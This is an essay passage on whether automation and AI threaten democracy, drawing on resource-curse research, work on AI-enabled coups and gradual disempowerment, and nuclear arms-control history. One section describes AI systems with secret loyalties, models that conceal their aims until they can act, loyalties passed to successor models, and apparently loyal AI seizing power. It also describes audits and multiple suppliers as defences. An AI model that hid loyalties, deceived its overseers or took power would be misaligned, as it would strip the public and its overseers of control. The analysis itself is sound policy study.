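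How much the owners of AI would fear voters depends partly on whether they could move their wealth. Oil fields can't leave the country, so whoever controls them has a lot to lose if the government wants to tax oil wealth. Von Knebel worries that computing power and data may be similar. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects the opposite, because digital know-how is useful almost anywhere and its owners could escape heavy taxes by leaving. Each may be right about part of the industry, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country, while a data center and its power supply have to stay where they are. But if the rich tolerate democracy because it can't tax them, as in Boix's version, it also can't support many people without jobs on welfare.

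### Seizing power without soldiers

A coup, an illegal seizure of power by a small group, would be the quickest way for automation to end a democracy. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make coups possible even in countries where they have been very rare. Plotters now have to persuade soldiers to join them, which is difficult in mature democracies because most soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be. Plotters with enough obedient machines would not need soldiers to join them.

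One danger is that machines will be openly loyal to whoever holds office. This could happen without a plot. An army that feared war might rush to replace soldiers with robots and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. If the two conflicted, some robots might follow illegal orders. Human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders, and the army would have no replacement for that check.

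An AI system could also appear to serve the army or the public while being secretly loyal to one person, most likely a senior executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 this deception was still crude and easy to detect. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because fewer people would be watching and a compromised system could build its loyalty into the next one.

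A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. They would have far better help than anyone else with strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and could keep their advantage secret. This would be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons, and it would make both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange.

None of this has happened. The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders consider this plausible within five or ten years. Garfinkel, writing four years earlier, cited a survey in which the average researcher expected full automation within 150 years. The first two dangers also require governments or armies to adopt such systems, so there may be time to set conditions first.

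Forethought proposes that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that no one person be able to command enough military AI to stage one, and that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need access to the models' training data and inner workings. They could still fail if the company they were checking had much better AI than they did. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging all advanced AI development into a single national project. Several projects of similar ability could check one another.

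Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on how large a force a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that a plotter controls the whole army. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two have hidden loyalties is 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and the plotters would also have to cooperate. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), and coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. So extra suppliers protect a democracy only if the loyal machines will act against the disloyal ones.

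The rule about following the law is hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is, and the machine would have to choose between them. Armies may also not want machines that can refuse orders. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government treated a possible refusal by Claude as a danger, although the possibility of refusal is the safeguard against coups.

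Wider access to AI also carries risks. Giving every political party strategic advice would make it harder for one of them to outmaneuver the rest, but helping everybody design weapons would be reckless. Forethought therefore suggests that several government bodies oversee military research and that the public get access to most other AI abilities. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, or use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. Forethought responds that a leader can't remove all the protections alone, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if it looked easy.

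### Losing power gradually

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They point out that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also without trying, because the economy depends on their work and spending. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. Boix's figures suggest that workers' share has already begun to fall, from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% since the mid-1980s.

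If AI did the work, most of the income from that work would go to the AI's owners. Competition would speed up the change, because companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that let faster, cheaper software decide. Companies would stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, which would make automation more necessary. States would face similar pressure from rival states. People might try to use their votes to protect their economic position, but companies would use their growing profits to influence the same politicians.

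Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild form of disempowerment from a severe one. In the mild form, people are richer than ever, with low crime and efficient public services, but have little say in what happens. In the severe form, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. The mild form might be hard to recognize as a loss, since the usual measures of prosperity would be rising.

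Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* applies the argument to government revenue. It starts with rentier states, which depend mainly on external revenue such as oil. These states get little return from schools, courts or roads beyond what they need to export oil. Drago and Laine expect states that depend on AI income to neglect their people in the same way, and for longer. Oil eventually runs out, so rulers of oil states have some reason to develop other industries. They also still need people to run their armies and ministries, work that AI might be able to do.

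A common reply is that people will always want human teachers, so some jobs will remain. Drago and Laine respond by asking who would pay for the schools if educating citizens no longer raised tax revenue. This is a good answer for an autocracy, but in a democracy parents can vote for schools whether or not the treasury profits from them. The intelligence curse would have to weaken voters' power before it could threaten school funding.

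People can check the resource-curse argument as events unfold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies made up a share similar to oil's in other countries, the condition for the resource curse would be in place. But Norway is a successful democracy, so we can't tell from revenue alone whether a government will neglect its people.

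### What happened in oil states

External revenue was associated with autocracy in ancient societies. Oil provides a much larger modern test of this link, and political scientists disagree about the result. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, to avoid mistaking a lasting feature of a country, such as its political traditions, for an effect of its oil. They found no sign that oil prevents democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

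Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s and wrong about the years since. Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 worth of oil per inhabitant in 1918, and only four countries did so in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data provide little evidence about oil's effects. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the industry in a wave of nationalizations that peaked between 1973 and 1976, and rulers began to receive the money.

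The difference between oil producers and other countries appears at about that time. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per inhabitant as oil producers. They also showed that the count of 53 countries was flawed because Haber and Menaldo had not compared oil states with others. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but other states became much more so.

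Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because their explanation accounts for both sets of results and they got similar results with any starting year from 1982 to 1990. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross wrote that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes autocracies last longer. The finding still depends heavily on a few decades in which democracy was spreading through Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. Some scholars think the apparent worldwide effect of oil is really due to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

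If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income. Oil that enriched foreign companies did little for local rulers. Most governments today don't own an advanced AI company. Saudi Arabia had oil on its territory even in 1950, when foreign companies produced it, but many governments would be buying AI from abroad. In countries that do have such companies, the profits would strengthen the owners rather than the government unless the government taxed or controlled the companies.

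The oil evidence is also mainly about autocracies that failed to become democratic, not democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, which the essays contrast, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That objection is fair, so the study of many countries is more useful evidence than the Norway example.

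Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for the next several decades. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, childhood deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because the threat of revolt led some rulers to win their people's support with public services. If they are right, Oman is weak evidence that people will be safe under automation, because automated policing could remove the threat that made its ruler generous. Neither country became a democracy, so people can also receive good public services without having political power.

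### What happened after the tractor

Farm mechanization led toward democracy instead. In 1966 the sociologist Barrington Moore argued that landowners who depend on large numbers of controlled workers oppose democracy. They want low wages, workers tied to the land and local police on their side. In the American South after the Civil War, they resisted voting rights for former slaves and also public spending on schools and welfare, which would have given workers alternatives. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) argues that machines removed this motive, because landowners who harvest with them don't need to stop workers from leaving.

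The change could be very fast. Machines harvested 42% of the South's cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. California had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961 and 1,000 six years later, enough for about 80% of the crop. In Malaysia, machines harvested no rice in 1970 and more than 80% in 1980. The workers lost their jobs, but landowners in countries such as Brazil later stopped opposing democracy, and some came to favor it. Land ownership did not become more equal in the meantime. Across countries, changes in the number of tractors were almost uncorrelated with changes in land inequality (−0.07), so a breakup of the big estates can't explain why the landowners changed their minds.

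Countries generally became more democratic as their farms mechanized, even when each country was compared only with itself over time. The link is weaker in some analyses that account for worldwide trends, which is a serious limitation because tractors and democracy both spread widely in the late 20th century. Individual cases also have other explanations. For example, Black Southerners regained the vote in the 1960s through a mass movement and federal law, and the cotton harvester may only have weakened opposition to Black voting.

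Even so, the tractor example shows that the simplest form of the dependence claim is incomplete. A ruler who needs people may have a reason to bargain with them, but he may also have a reason to control them. Slavery and serfdom existed because landowners needed labor. A ruler who needs nobody's work has no reason to force people to work, but he may also have no reason to feed them.

AI that replaced only some workers would resemble the tractor. Farmhands lost their value to one group of employers, but they could move to cities where factories needed them, and the state still needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. AI that could do nearly all work would leave displaced workers nowhere to go. Its owners would not need their labor but would still have reason to fear their votes, because taxes cost the rich more as their share of income grows, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Oil is therefore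 the closer comparison for full automation, provided that a government or a small group controls the income. Early automation could make some employers friendlier to democracy before later automation made everybody dispensable, so if democracy did well in the first decade, that would not be strong evidence that it would do well in the second.

### Reasons to expect democracy to survive

Boix's main reason for optimism is that rich democracies have hardly ever died. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, in 1996 dollars, and a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None occurred in a country above $10,000. He argues that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot, so the rich in a wealthy country mind taxes less and have less reason to overthrow the democracy that imposes them. AI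 should make advanced countries richer still. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, Boix adds that their incomes are already 10 to 15 times higher than when industrialization began, which should soften the political effects of automation.

If rich countries were stable only because they were also fairly equal, automation could make them less stable by increasing inequality. Boix replies that, in research covering all countries since 1900, high income cancels the harm that inequality does to democracy. He also notes that the extreme poverty behind many past revolutions and coups has mostly disappeared from advanced economies.

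A harder objection is that every rich democracy in Boix's data needed its people as workers and taxpayers, so the data can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of that need. Oil states come closest to separating the two, and several are rich without being democratic. The data also end in 2007. V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in its ratings for 2019, when the country's income was well above Boix's threshold, though a simpler measure based on whether elections take place might still have counted it as one. Von Knebel cites research showing that economic development helps prevent a democracy from starting to decline but gives no protection once the decline has begun. Only about one in five democracies that begin to decline avoid collapse.

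Boix also relies on elections to correct problems before they become dangerous. If automation hurts enough voters, politicians who want re-election will have to respond with retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology. This works only if politicians depend on voters more than on donors. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012, when they gave four times as much as trade unions. AI companies that need few workers may also see little point in paying for public education, which earlier industries supported.

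He is optimistic mostly about partial automation, which in 2021 he considered the most probable outcome. In his analysis, full automation would hurt even highly educated workers and make income extremely unequal unless machines were cheap enough for many people to own. He is also much less hopeful about poorer countries. Factories moved there for cheap labor, and if robots can do the work, companies may move production back to rich countries, closer to their customers.

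Cheap and widely available AI could prevent some of this. Boix doubts that automation must concentrate wealth in a few hands, because AI may make it easier to start a business as well as to dominate a market. He also suggests giving all citizens some capital at birth, funded by a tax on robots. They could spend the returns but not the capital. People would then have an income that didn't depend on anyone needing their work, although they would still need a government willing to protect their property.

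Resistance may come long before full automation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe, each change reinforcing the next, without serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Strikes, new laws and political conflict could therefore change the course of AI while people still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies and states to overcome it by using power in one area to gain more in another. Jedlička's point is persuasive about the early years, when a strike would still hurt. Early resistance doesn't guarantee a better result, though, because leaders who expect an uprising may hurry to automate the police.

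The most promising safeguards are those that take effect early, before anyone knows who will control the most powerful AI. At that stage, almost every politician and executive has reason to fear that it will be somebody else, and therefore to accept limits on everyone. The factions that settled England's government in 1689 were in a similar position. Once the public can no longer threaten anyone, however, promises to keep those limits become harder to trust. A rule then survives only if several powerful groups can still enforce it against one another, or if the machines refuse to break it. AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could be more dependable than soldiers, who have obeyed some terrible orders and refused others. But it would uphold bad rules just as dependably if it were trained on them.

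### Decisions that no human makes

In November 2026, some AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether people should rule at all. On November 25, the Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

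Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

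People governed by an AI they could neither remove nor check would be no freer than under a dictatorship, even if, as supporters of handing over decisions could argue, a well-designed AI would be more impartial than a dictator and better informed than most voters. This would be true of the rich and powerful too. Forethought warns that a would-be dictator might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal and later lose power to them. Having replaced his generals and officials, he would have few people left to help him resist.

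Amodei's distinction is less clear for government than for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while elections continue as before. An AI that decides who receives welfare is completing a task as long as officials can understand its decisions and overrule them. If officials can review its decisions only by asking another AI, and can't pay welfare without it, they have given up much of their control without voting to do so.

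## The nuclear record: monopoly, failed control and partial treaties

As the only country that could make atomic bombs, the United States had a monopoly on a decisive weapon from July 1945 to August 1949. It did not use that monopoly to rule other states, and it failed to put the bomb under international control. A few physicists had tried to keep the underlying science from dictators before any government took much interest in it.

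### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to think about a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron, an uncharged particle, would strike an atom and release two more, which would strike two more atoms, and so on. About 80 doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable and suspected that he wanted money.

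After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. Journals would delay printing each paper but record its date, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

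Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its findings. A news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result, and the proposal seemed to come from two refugees with no official backing. The team also needed discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they expected to arrive long before a bomb. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons an atom releases when it splits. Physicists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments.

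A second attempt worked better. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. By then Fermi had agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes research by Katja Grace for an institute that studies risks from AI, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. Even so, they may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

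One refusal defeated the 1939 plan because it needed every capable laboratory to cooperate. In 1940 only a few editors in one country had to agree, and the war had persuaded them of the danger. But the secrecy was also evidence of a weapons project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

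### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

During the monopoly, a number of people urged the United States to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists several American generals and newspaper columnists among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's nuclear plants unless it accepted international control.

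The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In a 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, reported in *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, he predicted that if war broke out once the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy continental Western Europe, the United States would bomb it, and the Soviet Union would bomb Britain. Scholars disagree about what he proposed in response. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he publicly supported a form of preventive war. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator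 (1996).

The two readings are closer than they look, because a threat can fail. If there was an 80% chance that Stalin would give in, a government that meant the threat accepted a 20% chance of having to start a war.

The American government never made the threat. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw no need to hurry, and they knew too little about the Soviet program to be alarmed. Leneice Wu of the Congressional Research Service reports in *The Baruch Plan* (1972) that two government scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, guessed it would need 20, but it needed four.

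The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. It could destroy Soviet cities with the bombs, but it could not use them to occupy the country or stop the Soviet army from marching into Western Europe. Ruling other states would still have required millions of soldiers, and American voters wanted a smaller army. The bomb was also a disappointing bargaining tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes became more willing to cooperate with the Soviets in late 1945 after finding that it did not help him in talks with them. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin a few months later, while only the United States had the bomb.

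### An authority that would own the uranium

Instead of using its monopoly, the United States could give it up in exchange for controls that bound every country. In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how this could be done. Their proposal, set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, after the two officials who led the work.

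The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a simple ban with inspections. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors in a country with its own nuclear industry would have to judge what its managers intended. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could do research and run safer reactors under license, using fuel leased from the Authority. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

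The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants against the country that hosted them. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones within reach and all of them would start making bombs at about the same time. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months, so the plan offered about a year's warning at best.

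The consultants wrongly assumed they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Another assumption failed later. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that people at the time thought good uranium ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much for anyone to control all the mines.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Authority but did not require it to run all the mines, which made the plan friendlier to business. He also made the plan tougher on violators. In his speech of June 14, 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and said that no country should be able to veto it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union relied on this power because the other members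 usually sided with the United States. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The veto received more attention than it deserved. Several American critics, including Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal plan had the same problem. The committee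 that forwarded it wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at any specific time.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Each side asked the other to take an irreversible step first, much as the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model asks the poor to go home before it pays them.

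On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. Talks continued for almost three years. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and the talks stopped that November. The United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with, and within a few months it decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

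### Why control failed

Stalin would have wanted a bomb even without the dispute over the veto. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Cables from late 1946 show Stalin and his foreign minister improving their counterproposal, mainly to avoid appearing to oppose inspection. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

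American leaders were hardly more willing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch came to believe that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it" (quoted in Williams, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). Oppenheimer later described the plan as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. Both sides therefore acted in bad faith, although many of the scientists who designed the plan were sincere.

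Better faith might not have been enough, because thorough inspections would have shown the Americans where to drop their bombs. Suppose the United States would feel safe only if inspectors could visit at least 70% of suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union thought that visits to more than 40% would expose it to attack. No number of visits would satisfy both. The Soviet government also had a domestic reason to keep foreigners out, since its secrecy hid how poor and damaged the country was. Americans had objections based on sovereignty too, and the American consultants thought that large numbers of foreign inspectors would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

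Secrecy made the distrust worse. Many Americans believed that a single atomic "secret" would let anyone build a bomb, and scientists could not persuade them otherwise. This made sharing information look like surrender and the monopoly look more durable than it was. News in early 1946 that Soviet spies had operated in Canada strengthened the belief. But secrecy was as much a symptom of the distrust as a cause, because each government had something it wanted to hide.

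Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure would have happened even without some of its causes, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as two sides of roughly equal strength or Stalin's death in 1945. This seems right. The weakest of the usual explanations is that a more tactful American negotiator would have succeeded.

### Inspectors and a bargain

Governments then settled for less. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to supervise such arrangements. The agency checks the records of countries that own uranium instead of owning the uranium itself, although the 1946 consultants had thought such checks too difficult to rely on.

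Its basic method is bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

The amount of plutonium unaccounted for is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program alongside the plants it had declared. Many countries have since accepted an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places.

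The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made these inspections part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations, and a member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Sharing civilian technology sometimes helped countries build bombs, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

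In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many members never wanted a bomb. The United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan with its own weapons, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs. But the treaty's inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbors were not arming, which removed one reason to arm themselves.

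### Limits on the two largest arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements once they could see enough of each other's arsenals without sending inspectors. By the early 1970s, satellites could count missile silos, bomber bases and submarines under construction. The first agreements, in 1972, therefore limited missile launchers and missile defenses rather than warheads, which satellites could not see. On-site inspections came only with the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was opening up Soviet society, accepted visits that Stalin would have refused.

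| Year | Warheads worldwide | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---:|---|
| 1947 | fewer than 20 | 1 |
| 1949 | more than 100 | 2 |
| 1959 | more than 10,000 | 3 |
| 1986 | about 70,000 | 7, or 8 with India |
| 2005 | about 27,000 | 8, or 9 with North Korea |
| 2026 | about 12,000 | 9 |

The number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986. Treaties and the end of the Cold War both helped. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty, because they no longer expected to need them.

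The last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement. The United States had already left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002 and, accusing Russia of violations, the one banning medium-range missiles in 2019.

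Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, told American physicists that the number of nuclear weapons was rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War. The rise is in weapons available for use, and it doesn't show in counts that include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Much of the growth is in China, which has about 600 warheads and has never accepted any limit on them. Inspection has also weakened. Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had enriched uranium close to the level needed for a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then restricted the IAEA's access, and the inspectors could no longer say where all the material was.

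### Secrecy at home

While diplomats argued over international control of the bomb, it was also changing how states governed themselves. The American bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so in one sense the government depended on many workers. But Groves divided the work so that most of them did not know what they were making, and so they could hardly refuse to help make it. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about a huge plant in Washington State, but agreed to stop when the secretary of war told him it was secret. He learned the details only after he became president.

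The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb under a civilian commission, as many scientists had wanted, but made this kind of secrecy permanent. It restricted all information about making atomic weapons from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law's successor to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on public sources. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

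Secrecy also kept information from elected officials. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave*, members of the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons asked how many the country had, what kinds they were and where they were kept. Defense Secretary George Marshall refused to tell them, although they had a legal right to know. In Britain, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without informing the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later from a brief answer to a question. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom D'Agostino (2021) interviewed, accepts that some secrets have real value but says it is easy to doubt that officials' many small deletions do much to stop the spread of weapons.

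### One person's decision

On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the army not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. The order put a civilian in charge of the generals, but it grew into a system in which an American president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. Officers check that the order really comes from the president, and they are supposed to refuse an illegal one, but they might have only minutes to decide. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

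The literary scholar Elaine Scarry built a theory on this concentration of power in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that the US Constitution divides the decision to go to war between Congress, which must declare war, and the citizens who must agree to fight. Soldiers can desert or mutiny, and civilians can refuse to enlist, so a long war needs some continuing consent. A nuclear war would be over before anyone could give or withhold that consent. In Scarry's view, a country with nuclear weapons is a monarchy in this respect, however democratic its elections are.

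The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons are despotic because a decision to use them must be fast, falls to one person and leaves the people it affects unrepresented. He also argued that governments concentrate power because they fear sudden attack by rival states, so arms control that slowed down a possible attack would also make it safer to divide power at home. If he was right, the failure of 1946 harmed self-government as well as peace.

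The strongest evidence that nuclear weapons weaken democratic control concerns the launch decision. The bomb is harder to blame for a general loss of democratic control over war. Since the US Congress last declared war in 1942, presidents have fought long undeclared wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq with ordinary soldiers, who should act as a check according to Scarry's theory. The law on who can order a launch could also be different. India assigns the decision to a council led by the prime minister, and some members of the US Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons. Dividing the decision is difficult only when a government insists on being able to fire before enemy missiles land.

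Nuclear weapons also let some governments manage with fewer soldiers. In 1957, for example, Britain announced that it would rely on nuclear weapons and end conscription.

### Why democracy survived the bomb

The United States, Britain and France acquired nuclear weapons early and have held competitive elections ever since. If the weapons strongly favored dictatorship, these democracies should have been in danger. The Soviet Union and China were dictatorships before they had the bomb, so it can't have been the cause. South Africa dismantled its weapons shortly before it became a democracy. Nine countries are too few for a statistical test, and most of the democracies among them were rich, which protects democracy anyway. Still, their survival rules out the idea that owning nuclear weapons soon destroys an established democracy.

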